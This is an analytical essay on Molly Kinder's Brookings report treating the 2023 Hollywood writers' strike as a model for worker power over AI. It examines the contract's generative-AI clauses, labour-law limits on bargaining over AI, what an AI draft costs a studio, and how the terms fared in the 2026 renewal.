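# Molly Kinder on the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as a model for worker power over AI

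## Kinder's report and how the writers won the 2023 strike

US film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The strike ended that September with a contract that limits how studios may use generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing works. The two sides also disputed pay, staffing and the effects of streaming, and the writers added AI to their demands late.

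Molly Kinder, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that the strike's outcome matters well beyond film and television. In *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (Brookings, 12 April 2024), she called it a "remarkable victory" and a blueprint for other workers, though she doubted that many of them could copy it. How widely the blueprint can be used depends first on why the writers won.

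### The report and its evidence

Kinder has degrees in political science and public administration, according to Equitable Growth's profile *Molly Kinder*. At Brookings she led a multi-year project on generative AI and work. Brookings' *Workers and AI* divides the project into workers' own stories, analysis of the risks to jobs, and meetings to develop policy. Hollywood writers were the first group in the series, which the Omidyar Network funded. In June 2026 Kinder announced in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that she was leaving Brookings. By August she was founding chief executive of a new organisation on AI and jobs, according to Your Undivided Attention's *Enough Debate about the AI Jobpocalypse* (2026).

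Her report draws on interviews, on data from OpenAI about which tasks AI can speed up, and on the public record of the strike. The interviews took place between 4 November 2023 and 16 January 2024, after the writers had won. She names six interviewees, all of them writers: Raphael Bob-Waksberg, Leah Folta, Cheryl Guerriero, David Goodman, Jackie Penn and Danny Tolli. She lists no interview with a studio executive, and the studios' side comes mostly from press comments, one of them anonymous.

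Goodman is a past president of the guild's western branch and co-chaired its negotiating committee during the strike, and Kinder thanks him for comments on her draft. His role makes him an excellent source on how the union's leaders came to care about AI, but a much weaker one on why the studios gave way. The report includes nobody from the studios' side whose account could be compared with his.

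### What writers stood to lose

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), West and East, represents about 11,500 film and television writers. Every three years it negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) over the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), which sets minimum pay and working terms. The AMPTP bargains collectively for more than 350 producers, including Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Warner Bros. Discovery.

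Writers in the film and video industry earned an average of $136,690 in 2022, against $61,900 across all occupations. But pay varies widely, and writers move from job to job with gaps in between. The MBA minimum for an original high-budget screenplay was just over $160,000. Television writers usually work in a "writers' room" of two to 20 people, at a weekly rate that started at $4,362 for the most junior. Residuals, the payments writers receive when a film or programme is reused, help support them between jobs.

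Streaming had weakened most of this before ChatGPT existed. A network comedy such as "Seinfeld" ran 22 episodes a season and gave its writers more than 40 weeks of work, while Netflix's "Bridgerton" has eight episodes a season. Some studios cut their writers' rooms from a dozen people to three or four. A platform that keeps a show indefinitely doesn't need to resell it, which reduces writers' residuals. In recent years, half of television writers worked at the contract minimum, up from a third in 2013–14.

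AI threatened to push the same trend further, and Kinder's Brookings report describes three fears. The first was that AI would replace writers. A studio with a long-running procedural drama could train a model on its old scripts and have it draft the next episode. The second was that studios would keep a few writers only to polish what the machine produced. The minimum pay for rewriting a screenplay is just over a quarter of the minimum for an original one. The third was that a television writer's guaranteed employment for a season might shrink to a few days or weeks, and writers who work less can lose their union health insurance.

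The third fear was about training. Television writers learn by working their way up from assistant to staff writer and eventually to showrunner, the person in charge of a series. Even dull tasks that AI handles easily, such as taking notes in meetings, help newcomers get into the writers' room. Tolli worried that studios would keep the showrunners but stop training their successors. This would disproportionately affect women and people of colour, who held over 80% of entry-level staff writing posts in 2020 but only about a third of executive producer posts.

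Kinder cites an analysis of the OpenAI data by her colleague Mark Muro to show how much of writers' work AI could affect. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks on which generative AI could cut the time needed by at least half. Muro's exposure score for "writers and authors" was 100%, and the score for poets, lyricists and creative writers was 88%. By comparison, *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) estimated that just over 30% of all workers could see at least half of their tasks disrupted.

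A score of 100% does not mean that AI can do the whole job or that the job will disappear. Kinder says exposed workers may simply become more productive. Neither category is limited to screenwriters. She also cites a 2023 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI improved the stories of less creative writers but had little measurable benefit for the most creative. If that holds in Hollywood, established writers stand to gain less from the tools than a 100% score suggests, and cheaper competitors are a greater threat to them.

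### The strike

When the guild's leaders began setting priorities in late 2022, AI was not on the list. Folta recalls in Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI's impact on their careers* (2024) that only a fringe group cared about AI, which sounded like science fiction. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, and by late winter writers were trying it. Goodman says they asked whether a better version could write scripts good enough to produce.

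The guild's leaders still saw AI as a future problem that called for some guardrails now. According to Kinder, the studios' response changed their minds. The guild proposed limits on using AI in scriptwriting and on training AI with its members' work. The AMPTP rejected them and offered annual meetings to discuss technology, which writers took as a sign that the studios had plans for AI. Kinder thinks the refusal may have been a strategic mistake and says several executives later admitted as much, though she does not name them.

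Guild members voted almost unanimously to authorise a strike, which began on 2 May. The writers struck alone for ten weeks. On 13 July the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, announced its own strike, and the two groups stopped work together for the first time since 1960. The actors' strike shut down more productions and delayed finished films. Talks began to progress only in mid-September, and from 20 September four studio chiefs, including Disney's Bob Iger and Warner Bros. Discovery's David Zaslav, attended in person. The two sides announced a tentative deal within days, and the writers' strike ended on 26 September.

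This sequence supports Kinder's view that mounting costs brought the studios back. It is weaker evidence about AI specifically, because the same settlement also raised pay, residuals and minimum staffing. Without evidence from the studios, it is hard to know whether they found the AI terms painful or fairly easy to concede.

### Could the studios lawfully refuse to bargain over AI?

Kinder writes that employers could refuse to discuss AI because federal labour law treats technology as a matter of "managerial prerogative", though the law is less settled than she suggests. If she is right, the writers won terms that their employers had no duty to discuss.

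The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Neither side has to give way on these mandatory subjects, but either may hold out until talks reach deadlock, and a union may strike. Most other lawful topics are permissive. The parties can discuss them and put them in a contract, but neither may insist on them to the point of deadlock. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, gives unions the same warning about permissive topics in its guidance, *Collective bargaining*. Even when an employer is free to make a decision alone, it usually has to bargain over the effects on employees, such as severance pay.

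In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained before replacing its unionised maintenance staff with a contractor's workers to save money. The Court reasoned that the same work continued in the same plant, the company was investing no new capital, and its aim was to cut labour costs, which bargaining can address. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to keep it narrow. In a concurrence joined by two other justices, he placed investment in "labor-saving machinery" at the core of an owner's control, outside any duty to bargain. Kinder's statement is close to Stewart's view, but the Court did not adopt that view as its holding.

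The employer won the second case, *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and dismissed the roughly 35 employees it had working there. The Supreme Court majority held that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract but not over the decision to end it. For management decisions with a substantial impact on continued employment, the majority required bargaining only where the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, it expressed no view on a list of decisions that included automation.

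Lawyers disagree about whether employers must bargain over replacing workers with AI. Proskauer, a law firm, advises employers that they generally need not bargain over a core managerial decision such as adopting AI for efficiency, though they may have to bargain over its effects. *Securing Workers' Futures*, a comment in the American University Law Review, argues that replacing unionised creative workers with AI is a new form of subcontracting, and so must be bargained over under *Fibreboard*. The employer's motive also seems to matter a good deal. In *Regal Cinemas v. NLRB* (2003), an employer blamed new technology for its dismissal of projectionists. A federal appeals court sided with the projectionists because the equipment had been in place for years and the employer's real aim was to save on wages.

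The duty to bargain over effects is better established. According to the NLRB's *Employer union rights and obligations*, subcontracting and other operational changes may not be mandatory subjects of bargaining, but their effects on employees are. Bloomberg Law (2026) reported in *Case: Labor Relations/Refusal to Bargain* that the board applied this rule in 2026 to a steel company that had shut down entirely. Protection during a contract is less stable. In December 2024 the board held that an employer may change terms on its own only where the union has clearly waived its right to bargain. That decision overturned a precedent from the first Trump administration, as OnLabor's *December 15, 2024* (2024) noted, and a later board could reverse the rule again.

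Kinder's statement is therefore too broad. A studio that used AI to avoid paying for first drafts would look a lot like the company in *Fibreboard*, since it would be getting the same scripts from a cheaper source. Pay for rewriting a machine's draft is a question of wages on almost any reading. Her version would also create a problem for the guild, since a union may not insist on a purely permissive subject to the point of deadlock. The studios may still have acted lawfully, simply because the duty to bargain has never included a duty to agree. Other unions have a reasonable argument that an employer who wants AI mainly to save on wages must at least negotiate.

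### Six reasons for the victory

Kinder's Brookings report lists six factors that helped the writers win their AI terms but does not rank them.

Kinder begins with support from other unions. Film crews and Teamsters helped to shut down productions, the actors' strike stopped many more, and teachers, nurses and hotel workers joined the picket lines. Tolli remembers 300 nurses travelling four hours by bus because AI had already disrupted their work. Kinder counts "a unionized industry, in a union town" as part of a best-case scenario, though she does not present such solidarity as unique to Hollywood. Nurses could join any union's picket line, but few call-centre workers could expect another union's walkout to halt the product they work on.

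The post-pandemic mood was tied more to the time than to the industry. Car workers, baristas, health workers and journalists also took action in 2023, and Kinder thinks that at another time the public might have seen the writers as an elite asking for more money. In a Gallup poll that August, 72% sided with the writers and 19% with the studios, although the poll asked about the dispute as a whole and didn't measure support for limits on AI. Kinder credits the writers' skill at telling their own story for the public's support. In her conclusion, she says that paralegals and bookkeeping assistants lack the writers' visibility, which comes close to saying that this advantage is specific to Hollywood.

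Kinder expressly limits only one factor, copyright, to a narrow set of industries. US law protects only works with a human author. The Copyright Office took that position before the strike, and a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Studios therefore share the guild's interest in human authorship, because they need a human to write any script they want to own. Banks and law firms mostly lack that interest.

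The overlap is limited. A writer who uses AI can still claim copyright in their own contribution, although the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone are generally not enough. So the rule discourages studios from doing without writers altogether, but it does much less to stop them from hiring a single writer to rework an AI draft, which was the writers' second fear.

Kinder's fifth factor is that the studios could not yet manage without writers. She does not treat this as special to Hollywood, and any skilled workforce might say the same, but she adds "for now". Bob-Waksberg said bluntly that the guild had to act while the machines were not good enough. Better AI erodes this factor more directly than the other five.

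The last factor is the writers' ability to endure hardship. An unnamed executive told the press that the plan was to wait "until union members start losing their apartments and losing their houses". The remark made the strikers more determined and won them sympathy. Years of irregular work had also taught many writers how to get by on second jobs. Salaried office workers with a mortgage and no experience of gaps between jobs would probably find five months without pay harder to survive, though Kinder does not call the writers' endurance unique to Hollywood either.

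Of the six factors, the shutdown and the studios' need for scripts cost the companies money. Public sympathy, the mood of 2023 and shared hardship helped the writers hold out long enough for those costs to build up, while copyright made the AI terms easier to concede. The guild also had an advantage that the report mentions elsewhere but does not list among the six. It bargained with the whole industry at once, so a studio that accepted limits on AI did not have to worry that a rival in the talks would be free of them.

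## What the 2023 contract says about AI

The AI terms take up about three pages of the 2023 contract and form a new Article 72 of the MBA. They applied from 25 September 2023 to 1 May 2026. The WGA (2023) published the full memorandum of agreement and a short summary for members. The summary is less precise in a few places that matter here, and the WGA told members the memorandum controls if the two conflict.

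Article 72's definition of generative AI leaves out "traditional AI", such as visual-effects software and programs that perform operational or analytical functions.

### The clauses

The studios agreed that AI is not a writer, because it is not a person. AI text is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the written work that studios hire writers to produce. The contract ties pay, credit and later rights to literary material, so a human writer does not have to share credit with a program.

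A studio may still give a writer an AI text and tell the writer to base a script on it, but it must disclose that AI produced the text. It cannot count the text as assigned material, such as a novel or story supplied by the studio, which would lower the writer's fee. Nor can it count the text as source material, the existing work behind a script, which would affect the writer's credit. The writer also keeps any claim to separated rights, which are rights to exploit the work in other formats, such as books and stage plays, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. John Rogers, a board member of the Writers Guild's western branch, said in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry* that a studio cannot treat AI text "like an ad or a book to be adapted" because it does not stand on its own.

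These protections cover only AI text that nobody has yet published or exploited. A studio could have evaded them by publishing an AI story online and then hiring a writer to "adapt" it, so the studios promised not to publish AI text for that purpose. But the protections would seem not to cover an AI-written novel that an unrelated publisher released for its own reasons.

The disclosure duty is narrower than the guild's summary suggests. The memorandum refers only to material that AI "produced", while the summary also includes material that incorporates AI text. A script by a writer who used AI with permission counts as the writer's own work, so a second writer who revises it may have no right under Article 72 to know that AI was involved.

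Writers need the studio's consent to use AI, and they must follow the studio's policies on matters such as privacy and copyright. What they write with AI still counts as literary material, so they keep their pay and credit. A studio cannot require writers to use a text-generating program as a condition of employment, though it can require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism checker.

If the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and plans to use generative AI. The guild may have to keep what it learns confidential. It kept its separate right under federal labour law to request information it needs to enforce Article 72.

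### What changed from the May proposal

The guild's proposal was much shorter. It would have barred AI from writing or rewriting literary material, serving as source material, or training on work covered by the MBA, according to the list of bargaining positions that the WGA (2023) drew up on 1 May 2023, the day before the strike. The studios rejected it and offered only annual meetings.

The guild won its demand on source material. A side-by-side comparison by the WGA (2023) shows that it also won terms that were not in the one-sentence proposal, including the rule on assigned material, the disclosure duty and the right to refuse AI tools. The contract also provides for twice-yearly meetings about each company's own plans, whereas the studios had offered only a general discussion of technology.

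It is harder to say what happened to the ban on AI writing. Read literally, the May proposal would have stopped a studio from generating a script at all, while Article 72 includes an example in which a studio generates one. But the screenwriter John August, who sat on the negotiating committee, wrote in *My history with AI* (2023) that the proposal "seeks to regulate" AI by ensuring that AI text is neither literary material nor source material. On his account, the dispute was about definitions, and the guild got the definitions it wanted. The guild's summary of the final deal supports him, since it still includes the line "AI can't write or rewrite literary material" even though the contract plainly allows AI drafts. Kinder's claim that the writers chose to shape AI rather than ban it therefore fits this part of the negotiations fairly well.

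Her claim does not fit AI training. The guild asked for a flat prohibition and did not get one. In Article 72, the two sides agree only that the law is uncertain and that each reserves its rights. Writers who have kept certain rights in their scripts, or the guild on their behalf, may still argue that those rights cover AI training. Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* described the guild as reserving "the right to prohibit" such training, which is too strong. The guild kept the right to argue that training is already prohibited, and an arbitrator or a court could disagree. The Bulwark's *Why AI's Creative Future May Be Up to the Courts* is more accurate in calling the clause the guild's "one key concession".

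The guild was in a weak position on AI training because its members usually do not own what they write. August told the US Federal Trade Commission after the strike that scripts are works made for hire, so the studios hold the copyright. Rogers told LAist that the guild would respond to training with everything available under copyright law. That threat is more credible against an AI company that copied scripts without permission than against the studio that owns them. A studio with a long-running procedural drama could therefore still try to train a model on its old episodes, as writers had feared. The two sides returned to the issue of training in 2026.

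### What an AI draft costs a studio

Suppose a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay for a high-budget film, which the contract defines as one with a budget of at least $5 million. Without Article 72, the studio could call the job a rewrite. The minimums below are the previous WGA contract's pay rates plus the 5% rise of September 2023. A treatment is a prose outline of the film.

| Job | Minimum fee |
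|---|---|
| Original screenplay, with treatment | $160,084 |
| Screenplay based on an AI draft | $117,279 |
| Screenplay based on a novel or other assigned material, no treatment | $95,951 |
| Rewrite | $42,653 |

The figure for the AI draft comes from the first worked example in the WGA memorandum. The studio owes the fee for a screenplay without a treatment ($95,951) plus the extra sum due when it supplies no assigned material ($21,328). In the plainer wording of the WGA's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, the writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay. The clause therefore costs the studio $74,626. An AI draft is even a more expensive starting point than a novel, at least in writers' fees, because the novel counts as assigned material. (The studio would also have to buy the rights to the novel, of course.)

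However, $117,279 is well short of the $160,000 that Kinder gives as the minimum for an original screenplay, a figure that includes a treatment. A studio that would otherwise have ordered a treatment and a script from scratch still saves $42,805, or about 27%, by starting from an AI draft. Without the clause it would have saved $117,431. If the studio would never have paid for a treatment, the AI draft saves it nothing, and only in that case is Kinder right that the writer earns the same either way.

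In the memorandum's second example, a writer turns an AI-generated story into a teleplay, a script for television or streaming. The studio must pay the writer the minimum for both story and teleplay. For a feature-length streaming film with a budget of $30 million or more, that minimum is $100,000, compared with $65,587 for the teleplay alone.

All these sums are minimums. Established screenwriters often earn far more, and a studio could offer one of them less than usual for working from an AI draft as long as the fee stayed above the minimum. The clause most helps writers who work at the minimum, as half of television writers recently did.

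### Kinder's incentive argument

In her Brookings report, Kinder argues that because the pay rule stops an AI draft from reducing the writer's pay, studios have no reason to use one just to cut labour costs. She concludes that they will use AI only where it might make the film or programme better. Writers can try the tools without risking their pay or credit, and may find uses that nobody in management would have thought of.

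This argument is persuasive for a studio that wants a human to rewrite an AI first draft, but less so for the other ways AI could save money, because the pay rule applies only when a studio gives AI text to a writer. A film script often passes through several writers, and each later one is owed at least $42,653 for a rewrite. If executives ran the script through an AI program themselves, they wouldn't owe anyone that fee. The guild would presumably object, since it maintains that AI can't rewrite literary material, but Article 72 doesn't expressly ban the practice. The article also doesn't expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI script that no writer has touched, though the studio would then struggle to claim copyright in it.

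In television, separate staffing rules give writers some protection that the AI clause does not. Once a studio orders a season, it must hire at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to 12 episodes, and six for 13 or more. The guild had asked for seven writers on an eight-episode season, and the studios had refused to set any minimum. The five writers now required for such a season are an improvement on the rooms of three or four that some studios had introduced. But a studio could still cut a traditional room of a dozen writers to six without breaking the contract.

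The staffing minimums do not apply to films, to series made for free ad-supported streaming, or to series for which the studio hires a single writer for the whole season. That writer could use AI, with the studio's consent, to do work that a room of writers used to do.

Whether writers can safely experiment with AI depends partly on how they are paid. A screenwriter on a flat fee who works faster with AI earns the same amount in less time. Television writers earn a weekly rate, and the contract guarantees them 20 weeks or the length of the writers' room, whichever is shorter. At the new minimum rates, a writer-producer (a writer at the level of co-producer or above) would earn $170,480 for a 20-week room and $113,712 for a 12-week one. A tool that shortened the room would therefore cost its writers money, even if they kept full credit. Kinder does not discuss this, and it seems to me a more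 serious problem for her argument than the gap over treatments.

The contract does not cover some of the work that AI could take over. The guild does not represent writers' assistants, for example, so Article 72 does not stop a studio from giving their tasks to software. AI note-taking can also affect guild members directly. Written By, the guild's magazine, urges writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings on Zoom, on the grounds that a transcript amounts to free written material.

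A studio could also break the rules by passing off an AI draft as human work. The guild can take unpaid minimums to arbitration, and late payments normally carry interest of 1.5% a month. But Article 72 sets no extra penalty for concealment, so a studio that was caught would mostly owe what it should already have paid. That is a weak deterrent if studios expect not to be caught. The guild relies heavily on its members to notice violations, and WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* asks anyone who encounters AI at work to contact its research department. A writer who suspects that a draft came from AI may find it hard to prove.

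### Who decides whether writers use AI

Kinder writes that it is "up to the writers whether and how they use" generative AI. This is about half right, because writers can refuse to use ChatGPT but need the company's permission to use it. The company can refuse permission even when AI wouldn't endanger the copyright. Its AI policies also apply to scripts it buys from professional writers.

Under the 2023 contract, a studio cannot make a writer prompt an AI program, but it can tell the writer to rewrite text that somebody else generated with one. Writers who object can turn down the job, which is much easier for those with other offers.

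In 2023 the company's veto probably made little difference to writers. Rogers told LAist that every writer he knew loathed AI, and he presented the consent clause as a way to stay open to future uses, perhaps in research. The veto matters more as the tools improve. Kinder hopes writers will lead experiments with AI, but the studios' policies determine which ones can happen.

### The sceptics' case

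Several early readers of the contract thought the guild had won less than it seemed. Vice's *The Hollywood Writers' Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* makes the point in its title. Grindley, in *A Pyrrhic Victory*, argues that terms meant to curtail AI implicitly assume that studios will use it. LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), published by a labour-relations consultancy, goes further. It notes that AI can produce first drafts as long as a human rewrites them, and suggests that the outcome was not necessarily the union's achievement, since studios already needed human authors for copyright.

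The sceptics are right about what the contract allows studios to do. The Bulwark's statement that studios cannot give writers AI scripts to improve is wrong, as the memorandum's first example shows. But allowing studios to use AI drafts is a serious defeat only if the guild's main aim was to keep them out of Hollywood. Rogers explained that the disclosure rule stops studios from undermining writers' pay, and the contract made a large difference to pay.

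Copyright does not explain that difference. The studios already had an interest in copyright when they rejected the guild's AI proposal in May, so that interest alone was not enough to produce a deal. It gave them a reason to involve a human writer, but no reason to pay that writer $117,279 for a job they could otherwise have called a $42,653 rewrite.

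## How the AI terms fared when the contract was renewed in 2026

In her Brookings report, Kinder warned that the writers' AI terms would last only three years, and she urged the guild to use its meetings with the studios to prepare for the next round. The guild held the meetings, and in April 2026 it agreed to a new contract without a strike. It kept every AI protection from 2023 but made little progress on its main new AI demand, payment for writers when studios license their work to AI companies.

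### Between the contracts

Written By reported in 2025 that the guild had met individually with every major studio about AI. The guild had seen no evidence that the studios were generating written material with AI or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material. In March 2026, John August, who co-chaired the guild's negotiating committee that year, said the 2023 protections "have held up" and the studios were not trying to replace writers with AI. His interview was quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*.

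No public enforcement record exists to check these statements against. The guild has not publicised any grievance or arbitration under Article 72. The studios may have complied, but breaches may also have gone unnoticed or been settled privately. The guild has an interest in telling members that the clauses it won are working, but a proven violation would have been useful publicity just before the 2026 talks, and the guild did not produce one.

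The unresolved dispute was over AI companies' use of writers' work to train their models. In a letter on 11 December 2024 to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, the guild accused the studios of having "done nothing to stop this theft" and called for "immediate legal action", according to IBC. The guild had to ask the studios to act because they own the copyright in most scripts. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but over pictures of their characters, not scripts.

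The guild also backed other copyright owners in court. Its AI page on the WGA site lists a November 2025 brief in *Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* supporting a district court's ruling that training on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use, the main legal defence for unlicensed copying. In October 2026 it joined two more briefs, both supporting the New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. Victories in these cases would help studios charge AI companies for scripts but would not by themselves entitle writers to any of the money, so the guild still needed a contract term.

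Studios had already made deals with AI companies. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, which makes video-generation software, train a custom model on its film and television library. Disney later partnered with OpenAI in a deal involving the video generator Sora, but the partnership had collapsed by the time the writers reached their agreement.

### What the guild asked for and what it got

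In 2023 the guild had asked for a ban on training AI with its members' work, but by 2026 it was asking for a share of the proceeds. ArcaMax reported that its formal demand was only to "expand" the existing protections. August said this meant "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work", which he compared to residuals. TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* reported that, according to people close to the AMPTP, the demand would meet significant pushback.

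The guild won a right to be told about some licences and to discuss them. Under the memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2026) reached with the AMPTP, a company must notify the guild in writing if a licence meets all of these conditions:

- It covers literary material written under the contract.
- The licensee is a third party with no affiliation to the company.
- The company receives compensation for it.
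- The licensee will use the material to train a generative AI system to create new outputs.
- That system is commercially available to the public.

The guild can then request a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The company must attend, but it does not have to pay writers anything, and the guild cannot block the licence. The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so the guild may hear about a licence only after the company has signed it.

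A studio would have to notify the guild if it sold scripts to OpenAI to train ChatGPT, but not if it used them to train its own model. It seems that a studio would also not have to give notice of an arrangement like Lionsgate's if the public could not use the resulting model.

The guild's two web summaries are less precise than the memorandum. The WGA's summary of the deal correctly describes a right to discuss a licence, "including any remuneration for writers". The guild's AI page mentions only a duty to give notice, "including any remuneration for writers", which could lead members to think that the companies have promised to pay them. Both summaries also extend the duty to finished films and programmes based on writers' scripts, but the memorandum refers only to literary material. A studio could therefore argue that licensing its footage does not trigger the duty. This could matter a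 good deal, because a company building a video generator would probably want footage more than scripts.

The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says the clause makes licensing "slightly more onerous" for studios. That is about right for the clause on its own, but it is more useful when combined with the right to challenge AI training that the guild reserved in 2023. The guild would learn from a notice which licence to challenge, and perhaps how much money was involved.

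### Why health insurance came first

The guild's health fund was in financial trouble. Companies pay into it a percentage of what writers earn, so it loses income when writers have less work. The cost of in-network care had also risen 13% a year since 2019. The guild estimates that a writer now has to earn nearly $190,000 a year for contributions to cover the average cost of care, but writers qualify for coverage once they earn $46,759.

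The companies agreed to raise their contribution rate from 13% of writers' earnings to 16.25%, and then to 16.75% in the second year. They will also pay contributions on a larger part of high earners' fees. The guild expects the fund to gain at least $321 million over the contract, of which $280 million is new company money. The guild last sought extra money for the fund in 2017, when it won a projected $66 million over three years.

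Writers are paying for part of the health plan's rescue. From 2027 the main plan will charge them premiums for their own coverage for the first time, and the most they can owe for in-network care in a year will rise from $1,000 to $2,500. In July 2027 the earnings needed to qualify will rise to $53,773. Writers will also find it harder to earn the points that keep them insured between jobs. Most minimum pay rates rise by only 1.5% in the first year and by 3% in each of the next three. In September 2023 they rose by 5%.

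The guild also gave the studios a longer contract. The new MBA runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual, and the studios had wanted five years, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the negotiators accepted four years to get the money for the health fund. The guild therefore used its most valuable concession to fund health insurance, which left it with less to offer in exchange for AI terms.

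### Writers' jobs since the strike

The WGA's *Writer Employment Snapshot* counts 3,138 television writing jobs in the 2022–23 season and 1,819 in 2023–24, a drop of 42%. The number of series fell from 362 to 228. The strike shortened the 2023–24 season, so these figures overstate the lasting decline. Screenwriters fared somewhat better, as the WGA (2025) told members that the number working was down 15% in the first three quarters of 2024 and their earnings were down 6%.

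In 2025, 27% fewer members of the Writers Guild of America West reported any earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report. The 2023 strike alone can't explain that drop.

There is little reason to blame AI for most of this decline. A guild leader interviewed by Michigan Public (2024) dated it to 2022, when Netflix lost subscribers and streaming companies cut back on new shows. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. The rest of the industry has shrunk too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* reports that film and video production had 289,000 jobs in October 2022 and had lost about 100,000 of them, roughly a third, by early 2026. It lists strikes as one cause. Those jobs include camera crews and set builders, whom an AI scriptwriter could not replace. Studios are making fewer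 films and programmes, so they need fewer writers.

The figures do not rule out a smaller effect. They do not show whether a studio hired one fewer writer because executives used AI to assess or revise a script, and they exclude writers' assistants, who are not guild members. But even full compliance with Article 72 would not have prevented the decline, because the article does not affect how many shows a studio orders.

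### Bargaining power in 2026

During the 2023 strike, Mike Schur, who created "The Good Place" and sat on the guild's bargaining committee, worried that the studios might tell writers "we don't need you" before the 2026 negotiation, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (Harvard's law journals site, 2023). That did not happen, and in 2026 the studios agreed to extend a rule that keeps two writers, besides the showrunner, employed during the filming of many streaming series.

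However, AI models in late 2026 can draft a feature-length script on request, which ChatGPT could not do in one go in early 2023. Studios might not want to film such a script, and the guild's account suggests that they are not yet trying to. *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) described studios and creative workers as moving from resistance to cautious adoption of AI. Better tools probably weaken the guild even if studios don't use them, because executives can plan for a long strike with more confidence.

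The shortage of work more visibly weakened the guild's position. In March its chief negotiator, Ellen Stutzman, was still reminding the studios that they had taken 148 days to negotiate in 2023. Yet The A.V. Club's *Oh, hey, the Writers Guild might not go on strike this year* pointed out that the guild never asked members to authorise a strike. The two sides settled after about three weeks. The guild's western branch was also facing a strike by its own staff, which would have made a writers' strike harder to organise.

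Of the six factors Kinder credited for the 2023 victory, copyright law and the studios' need for human writers still favoured the guild. But the writers could no longer endure much hardship. Many had been short of work for three years, and a strike would have cut off contributions to the health fund they were trying to save. With fewer shows in production, a strike would also have cost the studios less. This time the actors settled without a strike.

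The WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that writers had approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456. About 4,700 voted, down from roughly 9,000 in 2023, which could reflect either contentment or resignation. Michele Mulroney, president of the western branch, argued that the guild had put the health fund on "a sustainable path" and built on the strike's gains despite a shrinking industry. MyNewsLA reported that she and her eastern counterpart, Tom Fontana, promised members "vigilance between negotiations", which closely matched Kinder's advice.

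Marc Wells disputes that the guild had no choice. In the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually "didn't put up a fight" this year* (2026), he called the Hollywood unions' 2026 deals an abject surrender and argued that hard times are when workers most need a union that will fight. He is right that the guild gave up its main threat, a strike, before testing it in the talks. But he does not show that a strike would have won more, and the state of the health fund suggests that one could have left many writers uninsured. The guild's case is weaker on AI, where it presents a right to a meeting as an expansion of its protections.

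The renewal supports the guild's decision to fight early. In 2023 the studios said it was too soon to tackle AI and preferred to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). If the guild had agreed, it would have sought its first AI protections in a year when it was unwilling to strike and needed the studios' money for health insurance, which would have been much harder than keeping existing terms.

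The guild may be weaker still by 2030. Techdirt reported that it sued in July 2026 to stop Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., arguing that a studio with fewer competitors could pay writers less and hire fewer of them. The merger has since closed, according to a Deadline headline on NewsNow's *Writers Guild of America News*. Having fewer studios to sell to also makes it riskier for a writer to turn down a job reworking an AI draft.

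A long contract has some value if the guild's power is declining. Until May 2030, a studio must treat a writer who reworks its AI draft as the first writer, however good AI drafts become. But the guild must also wait until then to bargain over payment for training, or over studios that revise scripts with AI themselves. The guild was lucky in 2023 that ChatGPT had arrived a few months before scheduled talks. Had it arrived a year into a four-year contract, the guild would have waited three years to respond. The longer contract probably hurts writers on balance, because it protects them best against being given AI drafts to rework, which the guild says studios have not done, and delays bargaining over the uses of AI that the contract leaves open.

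## Whether other workers can follow the writers' example

Kinder closes her Brookings report with five lessons for other unions and for workers whose jobs AI could change. The lessons describe what the writers did, but they also predict what would happen if other workers did the same. The writers' case alone can't confirm those predictions.

### The five lessons

Kinder's main claim is that the contract is both a precedent and a blueprint. She argues that it proves a union can get employers to negotiate over AI, so other unions can cite it when their own employers refuse to talk, and can borrow its terms. The writers did prove that such a deal is possible. Whether citing it would persuade other employers is a guess, because the guild's contract does not bind a bank or a hospital. An employer who wants to refuse can reply that Hollywood is different, and can cite Kinder's own list of reasons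 for the victory as support.

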